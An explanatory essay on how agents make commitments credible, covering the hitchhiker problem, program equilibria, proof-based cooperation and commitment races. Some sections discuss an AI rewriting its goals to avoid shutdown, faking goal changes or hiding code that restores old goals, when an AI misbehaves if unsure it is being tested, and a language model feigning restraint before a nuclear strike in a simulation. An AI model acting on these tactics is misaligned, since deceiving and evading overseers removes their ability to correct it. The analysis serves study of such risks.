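A causal reasoner stranded in the desert would take a pill that forced him to pay the driver later, because taking it would cause the driver to pick him up. So he can get the benefits of being honest if he has such a pill and thinks of it in time. But he would see no point in taking a similar pill for Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made its forecast the day before. A policy-based reasoner can benefit from being predicted in both cases without a pill.

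### Can it be rational to become irrational?

Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. It is rational for the man to take a drug that makes him act so irrationally that threats no longer influence him, because the robber then has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Similarly, the hitchhiker may have an excellent reason to become someone who pays, and still be wasting $1,000 when he does.

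The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. In the 2012 thesis *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis objects that once a cooperator has reached an agreement with another cooperator, it is rational for him to go back to maximising his own payoff. Gauthier's principle also seems too broad, since it implies that the raving of Schelling's man was rational merely because it was rational for him to take the drug.

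Someone who builds agents doesn't need to settle this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson treats the players as computer programs and asks which ones do well against many kinds of opponent. A program that pays its driver gets home, whatever we think of the payment. The builder's problem is practical, because an agent clever enough to bargain may also be clever enough to escape its commitment.

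### How visible must a cooperator be?

Most agents are harder to predict than the hitchhiker. Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what benefits them most at that moment, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return and otherwise pursue their own interests. The rest of this section uses "exploiters" for the first group and "conditional cooperators" for the second.

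Exploiters would do better than cooperators if nobody could see anyone's disposition, because they would take the same opportunities and also cheat. If everyone's disposition were visible, cooperators would do better, because they would cooperate with each other and nobody would cooperate with an exploiter. To find the point between these extremes where cooperators start to do better, Gauthier used a prisoner's dilemma played once. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does.

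Let p be the probability that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a conditional cooperator who meets an exploiter mistakes it for another cooperator and gets exploited. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

Without any cooperation or cheating, everyone gets 1/3. A conditional cooperator gains another 1/3 by meeting and recognising one of its own kind, which happens with probability rp. It loses 1/3 if an exploiter fools it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. An exploiter gains 2/3 when it finds a victim, which happens with probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore

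conditional cooperator: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

exploiter: 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The cooperator's payoff is higher when rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, p/q must exceed 3 for them to do better than exploiters. For instance, if they recognise each other in two-thirds of their meetings and are fooled by one exploiter in five, p/q is 3.33. Their expected payoff is then 0.411, compared with 0.400 for exploiters.

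For other payoffs, let c be the payoff from mutual cooperation and n the payoff when nobody cooperates, with 1 > c > n > 0. The condition becomes

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n / (r(c − n)).

With Gauthier's numbers, the required ratio rises steeply as cooperators become rarer.

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
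| nearly 100% | 2 |

With a ratio of 3.33, conditional cooperators do better than exploiters only if they make up more than 43% of the population. Below that share, nobody has a selfish reason to become a cooperator, even though everyone would get more if all were cooperators than if all were exploiters. But if exploiters could never pass for cooperators, q would be zero, and even very rare cooperators would do better than exploiters. A proof of honesty that cheats can't fake would therefore greatly help the first honest agents in a dishonest population.

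Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model by adding accidental exploitation, which presumably happens when one cooperator recognises another but isn't recognised in return. He then argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula does treat r as given, but if everyone chose a disposition at once, r would depend on their choices. This objection is serious for Gauthier's theory of morality but matters less to a company releasing one new trading program into a market of programs whose rules are already fixed.

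*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) criticises Gauthier for neglecting the difference between causal and evidential expected utility. Even a causal reasoner has a reason to adopt a disposition if doing so causes others to treat the reasoner better, but would give no weight to the fact that a choice reveals a disposition others have already seen.

An ordinary maximiser may also cooperate if others can detect a change of plan in time to respond. *Translucent Players* (2014) models a player who intends to cooperate and believes that if he defects instead, the other player will notice with probability α and change her action. With Gauthier's payoffs, suppose he is sure that she intends to cooperate but will defect if she notices the switch. Cooperating gives him 2/3 and defecting gives him (1 − α) + α/3 on average, so he cooperates if α is at least one half. If he thinks she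 intends to cooperate with probability β, the product αβ must be at least one half. He needs no special disposition, but this doesn't help the hitchhiker, because by the time he decides whether to pay, the driver can no longer take back the ride.

### How can an agent show what it will do?

An agent could make itself predictable by letting others read its code. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers on AI safety often expected advanced systems to have tidy designs that other intelligent systems could check. Systems that grow out of large-scale training may be as hard to read as a brain. They may even be worse than people at convincing each other, because separately trained systems lack the shared evolutionary history that fitted humans for dealing with one another. Leskelä suggests that this could change if advanced systems learn to redesign themselves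 to be more readable in order to get better deals. Even then, an observer who understands how an agent reached past decisions might not be able to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation.

A third party could do the inspecting. Leskelä imagines several AI systems jointly building an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, whose only task is to check whether they mean what they promise. None of them could easily rig it, because they would build it together. It is unclear how much more powerful the arbitrator would have to be. The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet humans, whose brains are much larger, still can't predict it after years of research. The deals the arbitrator made possible would also have to be worth more than the resources it required. Relying on existing trust would take fewer resources. If A trusts B because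 they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for A and C to each other.

An agent can also hand the decision to a device simple enough for outsiders to see how it works. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. A simple device is more credible than a clever agent, but it can't handle complicated agreements or situations its designers didn't foresee. Nuclear warning systems have nearly caused launches because of unusual weather. Such a device also can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it, and Leskelä remarks that the Soviets hardly mentioned theirs to outsiders.

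The delegate can also be a capable agent with different incentives. For example, a company's owners may hire a manager whose job is to keep the company in a market regardless of the effect on profits, so that a rival has less hope of driving it out. This works only if the rival believes the owners won't overrule the manager. The owners could train an AI delegate for one negotiation and let the other side watch. But a delegate capable enough to carry out the agreement afterwards may be as hard to predict as the agent that sent it.

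A binding contract works by changing incentives. If the hitchhiker could sign a contract in the desert that a court would enforce half the time, a penalty of more than $2,000 would give him a reason to pay the $1,000. The driver would then have to predict the court's behavior rather than the hitchhiker's. Leskelä cites a standard theory that nations find it hard to avoid war indefinitely, even when they would all prefer peace, because they have no such court above them. Reputation can partly replace a court, but less so as the stakes rise, since an agent that could eliminate its rivals would have little need for a good reputation afterwards.

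Leskelä expects agents to find it easier to prove promises than threats. Most methods of proving a commitment need some effort from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. A kidnapper also can't get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they work better for threats than for complicated deals.

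### Could an AI change its own goals to bargain better?

The most thorough way for an agent to become trustworthy is to want to do what it has promised. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might rewrite its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The paper's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

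Miller and colleagues argue that if others respond to an AI's goals themselves, the AI can't get the same benefit by only behaving as if its goals had changed. If its programmers can see what it wants, acting friendly isn't enough. To have a reason to change its goals, the AI must expect the change to serve its old ones. This will usually be so only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to change its goals.

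Miller and colleagues apply the idea to threats and haggling as well as promises. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hated to accept less than $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. So being transparent about its goals doesn't always make an agent a better partner.

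An AI can also end up worse off by making itself unable to lie. In another of their examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and always raids. If everyone knows that it can't, it announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. The honest AI loses the castle half the time, so it would be better off able to lie if a raid does less than half as much damage as losing the castle.

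Once other agents know that an AI could make itself honest, they may distrust it if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that people could cast on themselves before a first date or a trial to force themselves to tell the truth. Anyone who declined would look like a liar. They argue that in very harsh competition, AIs might have to replace almost all their original goals with whatever goals made others treat them well, unless they could agree on a limit. Their argument rests on thought experiments and assumes that AIs can rewrite their goals precisely and that others can check the result.

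### Why might disclosure fail to convince?

A change of goals benefits an agent most if others believe it happened but it didn't. The agent could create this false belief by sharing fake code or by changing its code after an inspection. Leskelä adds that an agent could arrange something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection, so an inspector would have to search those surroundings as well as read all of the agent's code.

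An AI that says it has changed its goals may be sincere and still change back later. Miller and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI really does change its goals, but first hides a computer virus near its code that will later restore the old ones. It might also erase its memory of hiding the virus. With its new goals, the AI doesn't want to change back and can honestly say that it knows of no such virus, but this is weak evidence because one could exist without its knowledge. It would have to spend resources searching itself, and its partners would still have some reason to doubt it.

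An agent that can rewrite its goals once can do it again. If it breaks a promise and damages its reputation, it can rewrite itself to win back trust, so it has less to lose by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its reputation. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by each adopting both goals in equal measure. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies give in because, under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks make it worthwhile, and the former paperclip maker ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips.

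The AI could have protected itself by adding a rule never to accept a later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But a past goal that shapes which later changes the AI accepts may one day help erase the AI's fondness for thumbtacks. Partners can therefore rely less on an AI's new goals the more it protects its original ones.

### What if the agent might be the simulation?

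Simulating an agent by running an exact copy creates a second agent facing what looks like the same choice. Suppose the driver in the desert runs a copy of the man on a machine, lets the copy believe it is safely home, and watches whether it pays. A man who finds himself at home then can't tell whether he is the original or the copy. If he is the original, paying costs him $1,000. If he is the copy, paying gets the original a rescue worth $999,000 after subtracting the reward. So he should pay if he thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that he is the copy.

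This works even for a causal reasoner, because the copy's choice causes the driver to stop or drive on. The same reasoning would lead him to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecast his choice by running a copy. But the copy must care what happens to the original. A copy that wanted money only for itself would refuse to pay, and the driver would leave the original behind.

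Some people hope that similar doubts would make advanced AI behave well in general. They reason that developers would test a powerful AI many times before releasing it, so at any given moment it should think it is probably in a test. If it misbehaved in a test, the developers would shut it down. If there were several AIs, any invitation one of them received to join a rebellion might come from a tester.

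An AI does better to behave when sL > (1 − s)G, where s is the probability that it is in a test, L is what it loses by misbehaving in a test, and G is what it gains by misbehaving outside one. Even if it is 90% sure that it is in a test, it will misbehave if G is more than nine times L. Similarly, the coding assistant that could not tell tests from real tasks still did best by cheating occasionally.

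The calculation also assumes that testers reward good behaviour, as Alice does when she tests Bobble's AI. A dishonest Bobble would also test the AI before shipping it, but would scrap it if it *didn't* steal. If the AI thought the two tests equally likely, and failing them equally bad, they would cancel out and give it no reason to be honest, even if it were certain that it was being tested. It would need evidence about who was testing it and what they wanted, which being unsure whether it is in a simulation doesn't provide.

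Such evidence is even harder to find when the simulators are unknown and outside the world the AI can observe. If the AI thinks they are very unlikely to exist but could impose an enormous punishment, it faces Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives in to an extremely improbable threat because so much is at stake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might rewrite its goals to become immune to such threats, for instance by no longer caring about very unlikely disasters. It would then ignore simulators it thought very unlikely, including any that wanted it to behave well.

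## What happens when agents predict each other?

Alice can simulate Bobble's AI because the AI doesn't simulate her. Suppose she also hands her decision to a program, and each program runs the other before it acts. Alice's program starts a copy of Bobble's, which starts a copy of Alice's, and so on without end, so neither program ever reaches a decision.

Agents that could escape this regress might cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma, where one-sided simulation doesn't help. A player who cheats may lose the cooperation of an opponent who is forecasting her. In the version below, A's payoff comes first.

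| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1 each.

### Cooperating only with a copy

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action for its owner. Preston McAfee described the idea in 1984, and others rediscovered it several times. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs.

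In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld about where such games might occur. Oesterheld's example is a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the system's code. Trading firms have less reason to publish theirs, because trading is usually close to zero-sum.

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, avoids the regress by comparing the two programs' source code without running either. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

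But an extra space in one program is enough to break this equilibrium. It also breaks if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce the same one.

### Cooperating blindly once in a while

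Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need an identical opponent. It works as follows, where e is a small probability:

1. With probability e, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program to see what it does against this one.
3. Do the same.

Suppose both players submit this program with e = 0.05. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, but each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain. If the chain ends at the fifth run, the fifth program cooperates without running the other player's program. The fourth then cooperates because the fifth did, the third because the fourth did, and so on back to the first. Every chain eventually ends in cooperation, so both players always cooperate and get 3. The average chain has 1/e = 20 runs, counting the first.

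Now suppose B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time, and otherwise it detects the defection and defects too. B's expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. A's expected payoff is 0.95.

B can't gain by cheating only some of the time either. If B's program cooperates with probability p, A's cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and B's expected payoff is 1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p². That payoff rises steadily from 1.2 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1.

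A smaller e leaves less for a cheat to take but makes the chain longer.

| e | Average number of runs | Payoff to an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 |

With these payoffs, e can't be higher than one third. Above that, A's program cooperates unconditionally so often that B gains by defecting occasionally. The limit depends on how much a player gains by defecting alone. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) puts it at two thirds for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

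Some chains are much longer than average. When e is 0.05, about one in 22 takes more than 60 runs, which could be a problem if there is a time limit. Filan took part in a tournament of such programs that disqualified any that ran too long. Oesterheld suggested to him that a clever compiler could recognise two such programs, work out that every chain between them ends in cooperation, and skip the simulations.

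Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. His program only simulates the earlier rounds and plays the real game once. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates no matter what, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. This bothered Filan, who pointed out that most things an agent meets aren't agents. Oesterheld agreed that you wouldn't want to cooperate with a rock that had "cooperate" written on it.

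But he also argued that an apparent pushover might be a test. An opponent could randomise between a program that always cooperates and a second program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with the first. An agent that meets the first program can't tell whether the meeting is real or a simulation run by the second.

### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used logic instead of simulation. Their basic program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. This seems just as circular, since the opponent's choice depends on what the opponent can prove about the program.

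Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes the circularity. Let P be the statement that two copies of the program cooperate with each other. If a proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The code alone is therefore enough to prove "if P is provable, then P is true." According to Löb's theorem, any standard system of arithmetic that can prove this can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

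A real program can't search forever, but Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that consider only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Unlike Oesterheld's program, the proof-based ones never cooperate with an opponent that defects. One variant, PrudentBot, also takes advantage of unconditional cooperators, because it cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

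It is much harder to prove how a large neural network will behave than to prove how a short program will, whereas simulating either one only requires running it. Players can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld proved that his simulation-based program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, although PrudentBot has to tolerate a small chance that its opponent cooperates with a defector.

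The blog post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* replaces proofs with probabilistic forecasts, in an argument its author calls hand-wavy. It describes NicerBot, which is slightly more likely to cooperate than it predicts its opponent to be. If two NicerBots forecast each other correctly, then at any probability below 100%, each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. This is impossible, so both cooperate with certainty.

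### What changes with three players?

Oesterheld's program simulates one opponent at a time. If it faces two opponents and simulates both, each run starts an average of 1.9 further simulations when e, the chance that a run stops without simulating anyone, is 0.05. The tenth level then has about 600 simulations on average, and the process may never end.

The program could simulate one opponent chosen at random. But if that opponent defects, it may be doing so only because its own simulation showed the third player defecting, so the program could not determine which of them to punish.

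Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation there are, and each program simulates all the players at every earlier level. If the programs store results instead of repeating the same simulations, the average running time is finite. Cooper and colleagues describe their method as a decentralised version of a joint simulation device from earlier work.

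They prove that these programs can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem, but with programs as fragile as CliqueBot.

Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all are honest, and a lone thief gets 14 while the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9. This threat would deter theft if the two victims could be sure of hiring lawyers together.

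Suppose one pirate's program steals three-quarters of the time. The other two each simulate it with their own random numbers, so each sees a theft at most three-quarters of the time. If they respond independently, both hire lawyers at most nine times in sixteen. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the thief's expected payoff is at least 10.66, even under the best punishment available to the others. He would have earned 10 by being honest, so the honest equilibrium fails.

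### Which equilibrium will they choose?

These theorems allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching alone, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium even though each program can read the other perfectly.

The proof-based method can also produce mutual defection. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the logic does not depend on which action the players prefer. If two programs each defect when they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will find the proof and defect. Filan described this as setting up a bad self-fulfilling prophecy.

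Mutual prediction doesn't settle how to divide the gains from cooperation either. Suppose A's program cooperates 60% of the time if B's always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If B accepts these terms, A expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B does better to accept, because refusing would bring at most 1. A could demand even more, since B gains from accepting as long as A cooperates more than a third of the time.

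B could submit a program that makes the same demand of A. Each program would then read the other's code and defect because its demand wasn't met, leaving both players with 1. Both would do worse than under either proposal, despite predicting each other perfectly. This gives each player a reason to commit before the other has chosen a program.

A similar problem arises when only one agent simulates the other. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version of Alice's game that has two incompatible ways to cooperate and several equilibria in which she simulates.

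Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program might remain somewhat cooperative towards a partner who takes too much, but punish them just enough to make the greed not worthwhile. If A insists on cooperating only 60% of the time, B could cooperate 76% of the time. A's expected payoff would then be 2.98, slightly less than from full cooperation, and B's would be 2.18. Both would do much better than under mutual defection.

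Such a response requires B to know what division is fair. In this game the equal split is an obvious choice, but many real bargains have several divisions that someone could reasonably call fair. Two programs that each punish unfairness moderately, but by different standards of fairness, would still waste some of the gains.

### How can agents reveal secrets safely?

Besides its next action, an agent may want to hide private information that would help its partner reach a deal but could be used against the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second is strong or weak, and if the second refuses, they fight.

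Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong second country wins 70% of the time, so it expects 0.6 from fighting. A weak one wins 30% of the time and expects 0.2. If the first country thinks its rival has only a one in four chance of being strong, it does best to offer 0.2. A weak rival accepts, but a strong one fights, and the first country then expects only 0.2 from the war. If it had known its rival was strong, it could have offered 0.7, and both would have been better off than if they fought.

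The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find out which of two places has its weak point. The first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knew the right place, it would attack. If the strong country would lose more from that attack than it would gain from a better offer, it would keep the inspectors out and go to war.

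DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure depend on the other side's program. The second country's program reveals both its strength and its weak point only to a program that reveals its own private information in return and follows an agreed plan. In the example, the plan would include a suitable offer and no sneak attack, so the second country would reveal its weak point only to a program already committed not to exploit it.

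A player that submits some other program learns nothing and faces punishment. If there are several other players, they pool their information to choose the most effective punishment, while the deviator remains uncertain about the other players. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, any outcome that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting another is possible in equilibrium, provided every player prefers it to being punished. Disclosures have to be verifiable so that a weak country, for example, can't pretend to be strong.

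If each program waits for the other to disclose first, the regress returns. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's method, so their program sometimes discloses and cooperates without waiting, with shared random numbers to keep the programs in step. This leaves it slightly exploitable. If u is the highest payoff any player can get in the game, a deviator gains at most

u × (1/(1 − e)² − 1).

This is about 11% of u when e is 0.05 and 2% when e is 0.01.

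If a program's code contains its weak point, anyone who reads the code will find it, whatever the program's rules on disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box to read each other's code. The copies could report only what the programs had decided to do and disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the scheme requires. They also doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

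### Can agents cooperate without ever meeting?

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with others who reason as they do, an idea he called superrationality. Exact copies that face the same choice and use no randomness will make the same move, so they either both cooperate or both defect, even if they can't communicate or read each other's code.

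Acausal trade extends this idea to agents that are not copies and can never interact, perhaps because they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Each does something the other would value because it forecasts that the other will do the same. Each must base its forecast on general knowledge, such as what kinds of agents are likely to exist and how they tend to reason.

A causal reasoner would refuse to take part, because nothing it does can affect the other agent. An evidential reasoner might help if its choice were good evidence of what the other would choose. A policy-based reasoner might help if it expected the other to forecast its policy. These agents rely on being predictable instead of on contracts, inspections and punishments, because forecasts are the only link between them. Distant agents would have no reason to help one whose reasoning they could not predict.

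Suppose an agent can either gain 1 for itself or give a distant agent 3, and the distant agent has the same choice. A share k of distant agents help only those they expect to help in return, and the rest never help. If their forecasts are correct with probability r, helping raises the chance of getting help from k(1 − r) to kr. It is worth the cost only when

3k(2r − 1) > 1.

If all distant agents are conditional helpers, their forecasts must be right more than two-thirds of the time for helping to be worthwhile. If only half are, the required accuracy rises to five-sixths, and if a third or fewer are, even perfect forecasts aren't enough. The hitchhiker needed a driver who could predict him only slightly better than chance, because the ride was worth a thousand times the reward. That driver could also use visible signs, such as blushing, to judge him.

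Forecasts of agents that nobody has observed may be too inaccurate to meet these thresholds. Oesterheld remarked to Filan that people find it hard to tell how similar even a brother's reasoning is to their own. A distant agent would have to guess who else exists, what they want and how they make decisions, including how they forecast others. It would also have to guess which of many possible ways to divide the gains they had settled on. It could never check these guesses, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. If its partners' forecasts of it are no better than coin tosses, r is one half, and the agent loses 1 by helping and gains nothing in return.

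## When does being predictable cost an agent more than it gains?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player loses every round if the opponent can forecast the next throw. Kovařík and colleagues prove that being simulated never helps a player in a zero-sum game. The simulator can always ignore the simulation and play as before, so she expects to do at least as well as without it, and anything more she wins comes from the other player.

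In the number-guessing game with ten numbers, a perfect forecast is worth 1.8 a round to the guesser. If she can buy one for 1, she will do so every round and gain a net 0.8 each time, while her opponent loses the full 1.8.

The opponent can avoid this loss by using random numbers the guesser can't predict. Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum, but even a beneficial partnership can contain something worth stealing. In that case, an exact forecast can prevent the partnership from starting.

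### How can a guessable password ruin a partnership?

In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, a founder invites a partner to join a startup. If the partner accepts, the business succeeds and earns each of them 100. The partner then puts their profit in a savings account and picks a four-letter password. The founder can leave the account alone or try to guess the password and steal the money.

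| What the founder does | Founder gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| Guesses wrongly and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, and the founder would need to be about 92% sure of one before guessing was worth the risk. So without simulation she leaves the account alone, and both get 100.

Suppose the partner is an AI that the founder can simulate exactly to find out which password it will choose. Stealing the money then pays her 200 minus the cost of the simulation, so she earns more by stealing if that cost is below 100. The partner expects this and turns down the project, so the founder also loses the 100 she would have earned from it. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use. Promising not to simulate the partner would help the founder only if the partner could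 verify the promise.

Alice needed a forecast of Bobble's AI because she didn't know whether it would steal from her. The founder has no such doubt about her partner, and she could have done the project without the password. She can use what she learns from the simulation only to rob her partner.

A forecast that gave the founder only the probabilities behind the partner's choices would avoid the problem, because a randomly generated password would remain safe. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games, simulating only the probabilities creates an equilibrium better for both players than any they had before, while exact simulation does not. They take the game in which Alice can trust Bob's robot fully, partially or not at all, then let Bob refuse to play and add a password for Alice to guess. With exact simulation, the only equilibrium is for Bob to refuse, which leaves both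 worse off than if Alice had walked out. If Alice can learn only the probabilities, she can check how often the robot cheats without learning its password, so the two can still cooperate.

In the games without a password, both players did better with exact prediction than with knowledge of the odds. So how precisely an agent should let others predict it depends on whether it has secrets they could use against it. A company could let customers inspect its AI's code but have the AI draw its passwords from a random number generator that customers can't reproduce.

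### Who gains from a forecast in Chicken?

An agent's willingness to give way can also be used against it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare, by driving straight on, or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B dares | B swerves |
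|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver wants to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which each dares at random one time in six. In the third, they crash in one game out of 36 on average, and each driver's expected payoff is 2.67.

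Suppose B can forecast A's move and always gives the best response to it. If A will dare, B swerves and A gets 5. If A will swerve, B dares and A gets 1. So being predictable helps A if it will dare and hurts A if it will swerve. Leskelä mentions the classic way for a driver to show they won't swerve, which is to throw the steering wheel out of the car where the other driver can see it.

The forecast may therefore hurt the agent that has it. Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone paid B to simulate A in games like Chicken, B would always do it, and the equilibrium in which B dares and A swerves would disappear. In another of their games, B may lose even if simulation is free and optional. Without simulation, B gets 2 and A gets 1. A also has an action it would normally avoid, because another action gives A more whatever B does. But if B foresees the first action, B's best response gives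 B 1 and A 2. Once B can simulate A, there is an equilibrium in which A takes that action.

There is some experimental evidence that agents take advantage of predictable restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced, and in games without a deadline it mostly announced restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four such games against other models.

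In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated far more and won six out of eight. In one of them, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had just predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. The sample is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario. But the strike shows that a record of restraint can mislead a predictor when the situation changes.

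### Why might agents race to commit?

B could instead throw out its own steering wheel before it learns what A will do, and then A would have to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit before either learns what the other has done, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences can get caught in races to commit first, with disastrous results if they commit too soon. An agent is first if others learn of its commitment before they have fixed their own, regardless of when each commitment was made. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought for long or learned much about their rivals, when they are most likely to choose badly.

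Binding commitments may be more dangerous for AI systems than for people, because people can rarely bind themselves for life, while a program might be able to by changing its own code. If two AI systems have each committed to punishing unfair demands severely, but have different standards of fairness, they may have to fight when they meet years later.

Agent B might try to protect itself by refusing to forecast agent A's move, since A then can't influence B by committing. The blog post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this idea, arguing that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep two slightly overlapping commitments from leading to disaster. Refusing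 to forecast isn't enough in Chicken, where two drivers who don't forecast each other will still crash if neither swerves.

A waiting period might help more. Each agent would announce a nonbinding commitment, then confirm or withdraw it when the period ended, depending on what the others had decided. This would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. But they might then race to confirm first, and they would all have to accept the waiting period before any of them made a binding commitment.

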